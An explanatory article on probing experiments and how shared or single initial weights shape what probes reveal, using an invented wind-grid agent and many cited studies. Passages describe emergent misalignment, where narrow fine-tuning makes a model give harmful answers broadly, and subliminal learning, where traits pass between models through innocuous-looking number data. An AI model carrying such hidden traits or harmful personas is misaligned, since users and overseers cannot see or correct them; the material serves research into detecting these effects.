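# Shared and single initialisation in probing experiments on trained networks

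## What a probe shows, and where the initial weights come in

A neural network turns an input into an output through many small units, each of which computes one number, called an activation, from the numbers that reach it. Training adjusts the weights, the multipliers on the connections between units, to improve the outputs. The activations change with every input, and nobody decides in advance what they will represent. Probing is a way to find out what information they carry. A researcher picks a variable, records the activations on many inputs for which its value is known, and trains a second, much smaller model to predict the variable from the activations alone.

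Probing developed in natural language processing, where researchers from about 2015 on trained classifiers to find grammar and meaning in word vectors and in the hidden states of translation systems (Belinkov, *Probing Classifiers*, 2021). Others have since applied it to agents that learn to act in simulated environments. They often treat the results as evidence about the environment as well as the agent, reasoning that if a probe finds a variable, training in that environment must have taught it. Whether that inference holds depends a good deal on the network's initial weights. Networks that started from the same weights may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to their environments, and a result from one set of initial weights may not appear with another.

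### Probes and decodability

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a chosen variable from a network's internal activations. For a variable with one numerical value, a linear probe has the form

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $h$ is the vector of activations, $w$ holds one weight for each activation, and $b$ is a constant. The network itself stays frozen, and fitting changes only $w$ and $b$. When the variable is a category, the probe has one weight vector per category, computes a score for each, and picks the category with the highest score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, covers both cases with the formula $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, in which $g$ does nothing for numerical variables and turns scores into probabilities for categories.

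Decodability is how well a probe predicts the variable on held-out data, compared with chance. The network does not necessarily use a decodable variable, because the probe plays no part in the network's own computation. Belinkov discusses this limit at length, and *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) accordingly describes its probe results as predictive rather than causal.

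### The running example: a hidden wind

One small invented experiment will serve throughout. An agent has to cross a grid of nine by nine cells from the left edge to the right. At each step it observes its own position and the move it last made. A wind blows over the grid, and the agent never observes it. At the start of each episode (one attempt at the crossing) the environment draws the wind's direction, north, east, south or west with equal probability, and holds it until the episode ends. On about one step in three the wind carries the agent one cell further in that direction, so that

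$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t + u_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the position, $a_t$ the move the agent chose, and $u_t$ either zero or one cell downwind.

An agent that knows the wind can aim off and waste fewer steps. To know it, the agent has to compare where it is with where its last move should have put it, and then hold on to the answer. The agent is therefore a recurrent network: at every step it computes a new memory vector from the old one and the latest observation,

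$$h_t = F_\theta(h_{t-1}, o_t),$$

with $\theta$ standing for all its weights. The probe takes $h_t$ as input, computes four scores, and names a wind direction.

Two published tasks use a similar set-up. In the Wind task of *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which goes back to Dorfman and colleagues, a point moves on a plane and a hidden wind vector is added to every move. The agent can command up to 0.1 in each coordinate and the wind can reach 0.08, so a strong opposing wind nearly cancels a full step. The agent can identify the wind only from the gap between commanded and observed motion. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) relied on much the same gap in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. Their agents crossed virtual houses sensing only their own movement, and had to infer a collision when a forward step fell short.

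### Held-out episodes and chance level

The researcher fits the wind probe on the memory vectors of some episodes and scores it on others. All steps of an episode have to stay on the same side of the split, because the wind is constant within an episode and neighbouring memory vectors differ little. Otherwise, a probe fitted on step 12 and scored on step 13 of the same episode can get the answer by matching the episode. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) splits its probe data by whole episodes to prevent this leakage.

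The next step is to compare the probe's score with chance. With four equally common wind directions, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. Chance is often higher than one over the number of categories, though. In the Memory Maze benchmark, from *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022), a probe predicts a maze's walls from a network's memory, and a constant guess already scores 80.8%. A score of 82% would be close to worthless there but very good for the wind. Belinkov illustrates the problem with an invented score of 87.8, which nobody can call high or low without something to compare it with.

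Shuffling the labels measures chance performance empirically. The researcher assigns the wind directions to the episodes at random, refits the probe and looks at the new score, which also reveals whether the probe is flexible enough to memorise its training data. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, probed the recurrent memory of agents in two grid worlds. In one, the agent must find a hidden path by trial. In the other, a cue near the start indicates which way to turn much later. On a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, the probe scored between 0.48 and 0.51 with shuffled labels in both worlds, as expected.

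They also fitted a probe to the agent's current observation alone. It scored 0.53 in the cue world but 0.58 in the path world, so the observation in the path world reveals some of the answer. The wind grid has the same problem. An agent against the southern edge halfway across the grid is probably in a south wind, so a probe that only recovers the agent's position from $h_t$ will beat 25% even if the memory contains no inferred wind. The right baseline here is the score of a probe given only the agent's position.

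The choice of probe also affects what an experiment shows. Belinkov reports Hewitt and Liang's finding that linear probes tend to do much better on real labels than on random ones, while more complex probes can score well on both. This is a large part of why researchers start with linear probes, but they aren't always enough. In *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, the linear probe performed poorly because it had to combine the memory with the agent's position, and accuracy kept rising as the probe grew to four layers.

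### Initial weights and seeds

Initial weights, written $\theta_0$, are a network's parameter values before the training under study begins. For the wind agent they are normally random numbers. Fine-tuning a language model means training it further on a narrower set of data, so its initial weights are the pretrained checkpoint, the weights saved at the end of its earlier training. An initialisation is one particular draw or choice of $\theta_0$.

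A network with random initial weights $\theta_0$ computes $h_t$ by the same formula as a trained one, so $h_t$ already depends on the agent's recent positions and moves. If $h_t$ preserves enough information about them, a probe can decode the wind from it even though the agent is untrained.

A seed is a number that determines the sequence a random number generator produces. An experiment has several sources of randomness, and one seed may control any subset of them. In *Spacetime Emergence in the Memory of a Learning Agent* (2026), a grid-world study with five seeds, the agent seed controls the initial weights, the exploration and the sampling of past experience for training, while a separate environment seed picks the starting cell. Five such runs differ in much more than their initial weights, so the spread among them can't be attributed to the weights. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*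 (2026), the seed controls the initial weights and the random dropping of units during training but not the shuffling of the data, so all three runs in each group went through the same batches in the same order. The paper states this, and rightly calls its standard deviations a measure of initialisation randomness.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measures how much initial weights and data order each affect the variation between runs of a language model with 300 million parameters, using five runs per condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Varying either one alone produced nearly the whole spread, and the two effects did not add up. Representations may behave differently from loss, but this result is a reason not to assume that two networks with the same $\theta_0$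 and different data orders are near-copies.

Randomness also affects the measurement. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) replayed saved checkpoints of 30 agents with recurrent memory, changing only the seeds that pick the validation episodes, and the verdict on whether the agent had learned the task changed for 8 of them. A wind probe's score depends both on which episodes are drawn and on how they are randomly split between fitting and scoring.

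Readers learn little from "we ran five seeds" unless they also know what the seed controlled. Saving the initial weights $\theta_0$ to a file and loading them each time is a more reliable way to start several networks from the same weights than reusing a seed number. A seed reproduces the weights only if the program draws its random numbers in the same order, and an environment that draws a few before the network is built is enough to change them.

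### Four claims and what each one needs

Suppose the wind probe predicts the right direction in 70% of held-out cases, well above the accuracy possible from position alone. This result could be used to support four different claims.

| Claim | What it says about the wind agent | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The variable is decodable in this network | This agent's memory carries the wind direction | Chance level |
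| Training put it there | The memory carries more of it than it did at $\theta_0$ | Untrained control: the same probe on the network at its initial weights |
| This environment's structure put it there | Practice in a windy grid produced it, where practice in a still one would not have | Null agent: one trained from the same $\theta_0$ by the same procedure, in an environment without wind |
| It would appear from other initial weights | Agents with a different $\theta_0$ would come to carry it too | Several initialisations |

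It is easy to move from the first row to the second without noticing. Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear classifier on their blind agents' frozen memory to tell whether the last action had caused a collision. It was right 98% of the time on held-out data, against 50% for guessing, and ten of the memory's 3,072 units were enough for 96%. They took this as a strong sign that the agent had learned a collision sensor. Beating chance supports the claim that the agent has such a sensor, but to tell whether it was learned, we also need to know how the classifier does on an untrained agent, a control they did run when they decoded maps. Untrained networks can score well on such tests. In the cue world of Malegaonkar and colleagues, a probe recovered the cue from a memory cell with random weights with scores of 0.94 to 1.00, which leaves trained agents almost no room to do better.

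A higher score after training doesn't show which part of training raised it. Any practice in a grid might make the memory a better record of recent positions, which would make the wind easier to decode. This is a generic effect, meaning decodability that comes from the architecture, the initial weights or training in general, regardless of the environment. Environment-driven encoding is decodability that appears because of the specific structure of the training environment, here the wind.

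Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, give the distinction a formal shape. They trained a language model on text made of small programs that steer a robot around a grid, then probed it for the robot's position and heading midway through a program, which the training text never showed. Call the real rules of the grid $M$ and an altered set of rules $M'$. The part of the probe's score that the model's training on $M$ accounts for is

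$$\mathrm{acc}(\text{model trained on } M,\ \text{probe on } M) \;-\; \mathrm{acc}(\text{model trained on } M',\ \text{probe on } M).$$

The probe's task is the same in both terms, so whatever the probe contributes by itself cancels out. Measuring the second term directly requires retraining the model under $M'$, which Jin and Rinard point out is too expensive for large pretrained models. They therefore keep the original model and fit a new probe to the states the programs would have produced under rules that swap the robot's moves and turns around. They prove that, under stated conditions on $M'$, if the gap between the two probes is positive, so is the difference above.

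The correction reversed the ranking of the results for the two nonlinear probes. Their raw scores were higher on states at program lengths that the training text had not covered (about 52% and 58%) than on states at lengths it had (about 48% and 51%). After the subtraction, the scores were roughly 4 and 7 points for the uncovered lengths and 12 and 15 for the covered ones. The raw scores alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about where the model's knowledge was strongest. Retraining an agent on a nine-by-nine grid takes little compute, so experiments at that scale should include it.

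The claim "this environment put it there" also has to be interpreted for a fixed training objective. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a corridor task in which a hidden sideways drift moves the agent at every step but never changes the right action. A memory trained with a multi-step inverse objective, which requires recovering the agent's actions from the observations before and after them, kept 0.3 to 0.7 bits of information about the drift. Memories trained with two other objectives kept 0.08 bits or less. All of these agents experienced the drift, but whether a probe would find it depended on the training objective. A null agent must therefore be trained with the same procedure as the agent it is compared with.

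The stronger claims also require the weaker comparisons. Suppose the wind agent scores 70%, the null agent 40%, and the untrained network 70%. The wind agent beats its null, but the information about wind direction in its memory came from the random initial weights. Training in the wind preserved that information, and training in still air eroded it. This is an effect of the environment, but it would be false to say that the windy grid taught the agent to track the wind.

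Generality over initial weights differs from the rest because one can ask about it at every level: would other agents have a decodable wind, would training produce it again, and would the gap to the null agent remain? The question matters because runs can differ widely. In the cue world of Malegaonkar and colleagues, ten agents with the same memory architecture, trained identically apart from the seed and with no exploration bonus, ended with success rates from 0.52 to 0.99 on a task where guessing gives 0.50. These are success rates, not probe results, and the seed may have set more than the weights, but someone who trained only one of the ten could have reported a failure or a near-perfect agent. For language models, *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten runs at each of five model sizes, with each seed setting both the initial weights and the data order.

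### Claims of difference and claims of similarity

Much probing work compares two or more trained networks. Starting all the networks from one $\theta_0$ can help or harm such a comparison, depending on whether the claim is that the environments produce different encodings or the same one.

Shared initial weights remove a confound from claims that two networks differ because of their training. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, measured how large this confound can be. They trained ten copies of an image classifier on the same pictures in the same way, varying only the random initial weights. All ten reached nearly the same accuracy, between 84.4% and 85.9%. They then showed each network 1,000 test images, computed the distance between its activations for every pair of images, and compared these distances across networks. The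 distances agreed closely in the first layer, but in deep layers the shared variance fell to 44%, and to 71% for a second architecture. These drops were comparable to those they found when they trained networks on entirely separate sets of images from the same categories. So if networks A and B are trained on different sets of images and their deep layers disagree, the initial weights alone could explain the disagreement, unless both networks started from the same $\theta_0$.

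How far this carries over to probes is less certain. Mehrer and colleagues traced most of the disagreement between networks to where individual images sat within their categories. The arrangement of category centres was much more consistent across networks (0.88 in the final layer, against 0.44 for individual images). A probe for four wind directions relies on something closer to category centres than to single items, so a change of initial weights may affect it less than the 0.44 suggests. Sharing $\theta_0$ also leaves data order and exploration free to vary. Where sharing is impossible, for instance because the architectures differ, a researcher can measure the variation between random seeds and compare the effect with it. *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (2026) does this by comparing how far a change in the training images moves a network's representations with how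 far a new random seed moves them.

Shared initial weights confound a claim that two trained networks are similar, because the similarity may have existed before training. Suppose one agent learns in a steady wind and another in a wind that changes halfway across, and probes find the direction encoded along almost the same axis in both memories. If both agents began at the same $\theta_0$, this doesn't show that windy environments push agents toward this code. The initial random weights may already have spread the relevant inputs along that axis, and training in either environment may only have left it in place. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) shows that this can happen. Under one way of setting the initial weights, trained networks stayed so close to their own untrained state that the main differences among them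 came from the seed.

The clearest case comes from language models with a pretrained $\theta_0$. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless medical advice, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared models made misaligned by different training data, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Separately fine-tuned models shared one direction in their activations, with a similarity of 0.90 against 0.11 for the null comparison. On a quick reading, the different training sets seem to have taught the models the same thing.

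But every one of those models started from the same released checkpoint, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and Nadaf also examined that checkpoint before any bad fine-tuning. For each of four unrelated subjects, he extracted the small set of directions that separates the activations when a prompt frames the speaker as reckless from those when it frames the speaker as careful. The sets overlapped by 0.513 on average, where random ones would overlap by 0.00078. When he blocked these directions throughout fine-tuning, broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to none. Nadaf concludes that the shared structure was already in $\theta_0$ and that fine-tuning on the narrow datasets made use of it, but he leaves open how it got into the checkpoint. His evidence shows agreement across datasets, but not whether models built on other checkpoints would agree with these. The same limit applies to *Do Emergent Misalignment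 Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), which looks for common attention heads (components that move information between words) in three fine-tunes of the same smaller Qwen model, each trained separately on different data.

A useful habit when reading that networks are "independently trained" is to ask what they were independent in.

### Shared initialisation and single initialisation

In a shared-initialisation design, the networks being compared all start from the same initial weights, while in a single-initialisation design, the conclusions rest on only one set of initial weights. Sharing affects how differences and similarities between the networks can be interpreted, and the number of initialisations affects how widely the findings generalise. People confuse the two terms because the most common small experiment has both properties.

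The wind experiment can have either property without the other. If one agent is trained in the wind and one null agent in still air, both from a single saved $\theta_0$, the design is shared and single. If both kinds of agent are instead trained from each of ten initialisations, every comparison between wind and no wind is still made within one $\theta_0$, but the conclusion is based on ten initialisations. This is a crossed design, in which a network is trained in every environment from each of several initialisations.

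If one windy agent is probed against chance, with no null agent, no initialisation is shared, but the result still depends on a single $\theta_0$. A worse variant trains the windy agent from seed 1 and the null agent from seed 2. Each environment then has only one start, and any gap between the two scores could come from the wind or from the weights, with no way to tell which. Training ten windy agents and ten null agents from twenty separate draws avoids both shared and single initialisation. Variation from the starting weights then becomes noise that averaging can reduce, but if those weights matter much, this design needs more training runs than a crossed design for the same precision.

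Initialisation in Nadaf's study is both shared and single, since the study uses several datasets but one checkpoint, and his abstract states that all measurements come from one model. It is neither in the study by Mehrer and colleagues, which deliberately varied the initial weights across ten image classifiers. A methods section could say "controlled for initialisation" of either study, because the first held the initial weights fixed and the second varied them.

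## Why networks that start from the same weights resemble each other

The importance of the initial weights $\theta_0$ depends on how much of them remains after training. If training erased every trace of them, sharing them would not make a wind agent and its null agent more alike, and a result from one initialisation would hold for any other. If training barely moved the weights, nearly everything the two agents have in common would come from the initial weights. Most experiments fall between these two cases. The second is easier to analyse, and a little calculus shows exactly what the agents share.

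### The first-order picture

Write $h(x;\theta)$ for the activations that a network with weights $\theta$ produces on input $x$. For the wind agent, $x$ is the history of observations and moves up to some step of an episode, and $h$ is the memory vector at that step. Training in environment A moves the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0 + \Delta_A$. As long as $\Delta_A$ is small, the activations change roughly in proportion to it:

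$$h_A(x) \approx h_0(x) + J_0(x)\,\Delta_A .$$

Here $h_0(x)$ is the activation of the untrained network. The Jacobian $J_0(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights, taken at $\theta_0$. For an agent with 128 memory units and 100,000 weights, it has 128 rows and 100,000 columns. The entry in row 5 and column 900 is the rate at which the activation of unit 5 changes with weight 900.

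If we train a second agent from the same $\theta_0$ in environment B and replay the same recorded histories through both agents, the second agent's activations are $h_B(x) \approx h_0(x) + J_0(x)\,\Delta_B$, with the same $h_0$ and $J_0$ as for the first agent. The histories must be the same because the two agents walk differently, which alone would make their memories differ.

The two weight changes will overlap as well. An agent in any nine-by-nine grid has to learn that moving east pays and that the edges block it, whatever the wind does. Both agents also start with the same policy, so they make similar early mistakes and receive similar early corrections. Call the common part of the change $\Delta_g$ and the remainders $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$. Then

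$$h_A(x) \approx \underbrace{h_0(x)}_{\text{inherited structure}} + \underbrace{J_0(x)\,\Delta_g}_{\text{generic drift}} + \underbrace{J_0(x)\,\delta_A}_{\text{specific to A}} ,$$

and $h_B$ has the same first two terms. Inherited structure is whatever the network's activations already contained before training. Generic drift is the change that training would have produced in either environment. Environment-driven encoding can only sit in the last term, and that is the only term left when we subtract one agent from the other:

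$$h_A(x) - h_B(x) \approx J_0(x)\,(\delta_A - \delta_B).$$

Subtraction therefore clears the shared start out of a claim of difference, while a claim of similarity keeps both shared terms.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the memory vectors for north and south winds lie 1.0 apart along the axis a probe reads, in an agent trained in a steady wind. The untrained network might already have separated them by 0.6 through its record of recent positions, and general practice in a grid might have added 0.3, leaving 0.1 for the steady wind itself. An agent trained from the same weights in a wind that changes halfway might reach 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 1.05. The two encodings look nearly identical, but 0.9 of the separation in each has nothing to do with the kind of wind the agent trained in.

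The split between $\Delta_g$ and $\delta_A$ depends on which environments we compare. Agents trained in steady wind and in changing wind both learn that there is a wind, so what they learn about its presence counts as common. If we compare either of them with an agent trained in still air, it counts as specific. So if both environments contain the structure under study, a real effect of that structure can look like generic drift.

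When two networks start from different weights, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_0'$, none of this cancels, because both the inherited terms and the Jacobians differ. Even if training added the same update to both sets of weights, the networks' activations would change differently.

### How small the change has to be

The approximation keeps the term proportional to $\Delta_A$ and drops terms that grow with its square, so halving the weight change cuts the error to about a quarter. Researchers call training "lazy" when the weights move so little that the Jacobian stays close to $J_0$ throughout. The network then behaves like a linear model with fixed features, and training only changes how it combines them. Very wide networks tend towards this regime because, when many weights act together, each has to change only slightly.

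Small agents that learn from scratch often don't train in the lazy regime. Once the weights have moved far enough to change $J$, the network is building features that it did not have at $\theta_0$, and we can no longer treat $h_A$ as $h_0$ with something added. In a recurrent network, an approximation that is good at step 3 can be poor by step 30, because the memory vector has by then passed through the same weights thirty times. Fine-tuning a pretrained checkpoint is more promising, since the changes are usually, though not always, small next to the weights themselves.

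The first-order approximation can be tested with little compute by running the network at $\theta_0 + \alpha\Delta_A$ for a few values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and recording the activations on a fixed set of inputs. Here $\theta_0$ is the weights before training and $\Delta_A$ is the change during training. If the approximation holds, every activation moves in a straight line from its untrained to its trained value as $\alpha$ increases. If the paths bend, the three-way split above is only a rough approximation.

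*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Fort and colleagues that a linear approximation fits the path of training well once an initial chaotic phase is over. An expansion around the weights a short way into training may therefore work where one around $\theta_0$ fails. But the two agents spend the chaotic phase in different environments, so by the end of it they no longer share a point to expand around.

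### Unit labels and low-loss regions

Two other routes by which a common start leaves networks alike don't depend on small weight changes.

The first reason is the numbering of hidden units. Swapping units 17 and 40 of a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. There is therefore no reason for unit 17 to play the same role in two networks that start from independent random weights. A probe's weights refer to units by position, so a probe trained on one network may fail on the other for that reason alone. When both networks start from the same $\theta_0$, unit 17 starts with the same function in both. Gradient descent then changes that function in small steps, so units are very unlikely to swap roles entirely.

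The other route concerns where in the space of weights the networks end up. Imagine the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as a height above that space. Take two trained networks, with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and walk in a straight line from one to the other. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the height along the way exceeds what we would get by interpolating between the two ends:

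$$\sup_{0<\alpha<1}\; \ell\big(\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2\big) - \alpha\,\ell(\theta_1) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta_2).$$

A barrier near zero suggests that both networks lie in one connected low-loss region. Kwok and colleagues recount the history of this idea. In 2020 Frankle and colleagues trained a network for a while, then trained two copies of it with different batch orders and different random alterations of the images. Copies made very early in training ended up with a barrier between them, but copies made later did not. In the same year Neyshabur and colleagues found that networks fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint generally stay in one region, though Juneja and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuned language models can end up in different ones.

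Barriers provide only indirect evidence for probing. Kwok and colleagues found that even pairs of networks with no barrier between them had measurably different representations, and they suggest that such networks can still treat individual examples differently. Measuring a barrier also requires a single loss, but an agent trained in the windy grid and one trained in still air minimise different losses. A researcher has to pick one of them, and the result may depend on that choice.

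### A trace of the seed in trained transformers

In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of $\theta_0$ that remain after long training has moved the weights far. They studied transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and began by feeding random sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) to untrained networks. The next token that a small GPT-2-style network predicted most often came up 58.5 times as often as the most common token in a purely random draw, although one would expect the predictions to scatter evenly over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

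The token a network predicted most often depended on the seed. Li and colleagues kept the token embeddings fixed, so that tokens were comparable across networks, and varied the rest of the initial weights. At every sequence length they tried, a network of 1.2 billion parameters predicted token 23,062 most often under seed 42 and token 20,694 under seed 43. However, the small GPT-2-style network under seed 42 had a different top token at each of three lengths, and a small LLaMA-style network had only a weak preference, with its top token making up less than 0.1% of predictions.

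The cause is fairly simple. Many networks use units that pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, or nearly so. Such a unit has a positive average output whatever the input. If its incoming signal follows a standard normal distribution, its mean output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and its mean square is $1/2$. Two unrelated inputs therefore produce activation vectors with an expected cosine similarity of

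$$\frac{(1/\sqrt{2\pi})^2}{1/2} = \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.32$$

after a single layer, where independent vectors would have zero. Stacking a second such layer raises it to about 0.49. Attention, which at random initial weights does little more than average over the tokens seen so far, pushes it up much faster, because averaging cancels the parts of the vectors that differ and keeps the part they share. In a simplified model with one layer of such units followed by averaging over $T$ tokens, the similarity between unrelated sequences is $T/(T+\pi-1)$, or about 0.98 for 128 tokens. With a symmetrical unit in place of the lopsided one, the effect disappears. The direction in which everything bunches up depends on the random weights, so each seed has its own.

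A direction that all inputs share is inherited structure in the sense of $h_0$, but its importance for probing is easy to overrate. It carries no information about which input the network received, so a linear probe absorbs it into the constant $b$, and it doesn't help distinguish a north wind from a south wind. It can cause problems, for instance by inflating the cosine similarity between two networks' activations, or by shifting activations away from those on which another network's probe was trained. Decodability depends on whether the variation from input to input survives.

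Li and colleagues trained the seed-42 network on web text, saving checkpoints as they went, and picked the 50 output dimensions that the untrained network favoured most. For each dimension, they correlated the untrained network's values with a checkpoint's values over 10,000 random sequences. The correlations were small but consistently higher than those for models from another seed, although the two distributions overlapped.

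Li and colleagues turn this into a test called SeedPrint. They feed the same random inputs to two models and find the hidden dimensions with high average activation in both. For each of these dimensions, they compute a rank correlation between the two models across inputs. They then compare the whole set of correlations with what two matrices of random numbers would give, and infer common ancestry when the p-value is below 0.01.

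The test gave the right answer in every reported case on LLaMA-style networks from four seeds. Untrained networks from different seeds gave p-values between 0.34 and 0.68. Comparing each initial network with its own descendant, after training on about ten billion tokens, gave values from about 0.003 down to below one in a billion. Descendants of a different seed, trained on the same text in the same order, gave values from 0.035 to 0.49, so identical training data did not make the networks converge on one fingerprint, though the 0.035 shows that the choice of threshold matters. The test also recognised fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2-7B. One of these had trained on a further 500 billion tokens and gave a p-value of 0.002, compared with $10^{-41}$ for a version trained on a further five million.

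These networks were far from the lazy regime. For seed 123, the cosine similarity between all the initial weights and all the trained weights was 0.58, and a standard similarity score between the two networks' representations, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.37. So a trace of $\theta_0$ can remain even when the first-order approximation is no longer accurate. The p-values don't measure how large this trace is. With thousands of inputs, a statistical test can detect a correlation far too weak to change a wind probe's accuracy by even one percentage point.

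### Changing the weights and the data order separately

Subliminal learning, a phenomenon described by Cloud and colleagues, provides further evidence. They gave a language model, the teacher, a preference such as a love of owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the plain numbers and trained a second model, the student, on them. The student came to prefer owls too. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues claimed that this requires the teacher and student to share a base model.

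The first-order picture gives a reason to expect that. Let $f$ be a network's output and, for this argument only, let $J_0$ hold the derivatives of $f$. The teacher has moved from $\theta_0$ by $\Delta_T$, so its output on any input is about $f_0(x) + J_0(x)\Delta_T$. A student at $\theta_0$ that takes one small gradient step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's outputs, with half the squared error as its loss, changes its weights by

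$$\Delta_S = \eta \sum_x J_0(x)^\top J_0(x)\,\Delta_T .$$

The overlap between the two changes is then

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta \sum_x \lVert J_0(x)\,\Delta_T \rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0 .$$

When a student starts from the teacher's initial weights and is trained to imitate the teacher's outputs, a small gradient step can't move it against the teacher's own weight change. The step moves the student partly in the same direction, unless the teacher's change has no first-order effect on its outputs for the training inputs. This holds whatever the inputs are about, even if they are number sequences. A student that starts from other weights has a different Jacobian and a different starting output, so the dot product of its step and the teacher's change has no fixed sign. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this sort and saw no transfer between independently initialised models.

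Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, accept the requirement of shared initialisation. They argue that the link between a preference and particular numbers is mostly an accident of the weights, so a student can decode it only if its own weights have the same link. They tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noised copy as both teacher and student. Transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma 2B and 1.3 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, even though the noise had no meaning for the student to pick up. The arbitrary features of a random $\theta_0$ can presumably also support transfer between models that share them.

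However, the strict requirement has not held up. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models, and they note that others had found the same. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the roles of initial weights and pretraining data separately. They compared 160-million-parameter Pythia models that share initial weights, the order of the pretraining data, both or neither. They had to retrain the models with new weights and the old data order, because the published ones turned out to have the original weights. They ran a similar experiment on one-billion-parameter OLMo models, varying the initial weights and the whole pretraining corpus rather than just its order.

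In each case they fine-tuned a teacher to favour an animal, trained students on numbers it generated under many different settings, and trained control students on numbers from a teacher with no such preference. The table gives the share of students that assigned the animal a higher probability than the best control did, and the median gain in probability among those students.

| What teacher and student share | Students that beat the best control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
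|---|---|---|
| Pythia: everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: initial weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: everything (same model) | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: initial weights, not corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: corpus, not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Every row is well above chance. Among Pythia pairs that shared neither initial weights nor data order, 5,010 students beat the best control. Randomly relabelling students and controls gave a count above 586 only 5% of the time. Transfer therefore does not require shared initial weights.

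Shared initial weights do help in Pythia. Changing the data order while keeping the weights lowers performance a lot, but changing the weights lowers it more, and once the weights differ, sharing a data order has no reliably detectable benefit. In the OLMo rows, however, models with the same initial weights and different corpora did no better than models that shared neither, and Tang and colleagues found no significant difference among the three mismatched conditions. A new corpus is a bigger change than a new order and may erase more of $\theta_0$, or the larger OLMo models may retain less of it. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

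The student's training method also matters. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, the preference transferred in all four Pythia conditions, and pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. Feng and colleagues held the base model fixed and found that a student that could change all its weights named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while one restricted to a very simple update did so 87% of the time.

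All these numbers measure whether a trait passes from one model to another through training data, not probe accuracy. They are relevant to probing because transfer depends on how two networks respond to the same weight change, which $J_0$ describes in the first-order picture. Strong transfer between two networks suggests that their internals still correspond in some respects, but it doesn't imply that a probe would find the wind equally well in both or along the same axis.

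### Small perturbations that separate networks

The evidence so far suggests that networks with a shared $\theta_0$ sometimes stay fairly similar during training. There is also good evidence that networks with identical starting weights can easily diverge.

Kwok and colleagues trained an image classifier up to some moment, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies on the same batches in the same order, with the same random alterations of the images, so that any later difference came from the change in weights. For a small residual network trained on a standard set of images, changing the weights at the start of training by only 0.01% of their initial scale, or changing a single weight, was enough to leave a large loss barrier between the copies at the end.

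The sensitivity fades quickly. The same nudges did far less damage when Kwok and colleagues applied them 0.5% of the way through training, and past the halfway point only nudges of about 10% of the initial scale left any barrier. They also matched up the copies' hidden units, in case the copies differed only in how those units were numbered. This did not lower the barriers, which they take as a sign that the copies had come to compute different functions. Earlier and larger nudges also left the copies' internal representations further apart.

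Training choices affected this instability. The most stable network tested was wider and shallower, perhaps because it is closer to the lazy regime. Adding a longer warm-up, the period in which the learning rate rises from near zero, helped further but did not eliminate the barriers at initialisation. Pretrained networks were far more stable than randomly initialised ones, which fits the older findings about fine-tuning, but more pretraining was not always better. On two of five language tasks, the checkpoint of the language model BERT with the most pretraining had the largest barriers.

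Tang and colleagues found the same effect by accident. They retrained a Pythia model with its original initial weights, data order and training code version, but on eight processors instead of the original 32. This changed the order in which numbers were added, and so the rounding. Transfer between the rerun and the original was only about as strong as between two models with the same initial weights but different data orders.

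The relevant evidence for agents comes from *MultiSTEVE-1s*, a collection of 140 versions of VPT, OpenAI's Minecraft-playing agent, all fine-tuned to follow instructions with the same procedure and settings. Some runs differed only in the least significant bit of one initialised weight, about the smallest change a computer can represent. Others differed in everything random about the weight initialisation and the data. The agents in the first group behaved nearly as differently from one another as those in the second.

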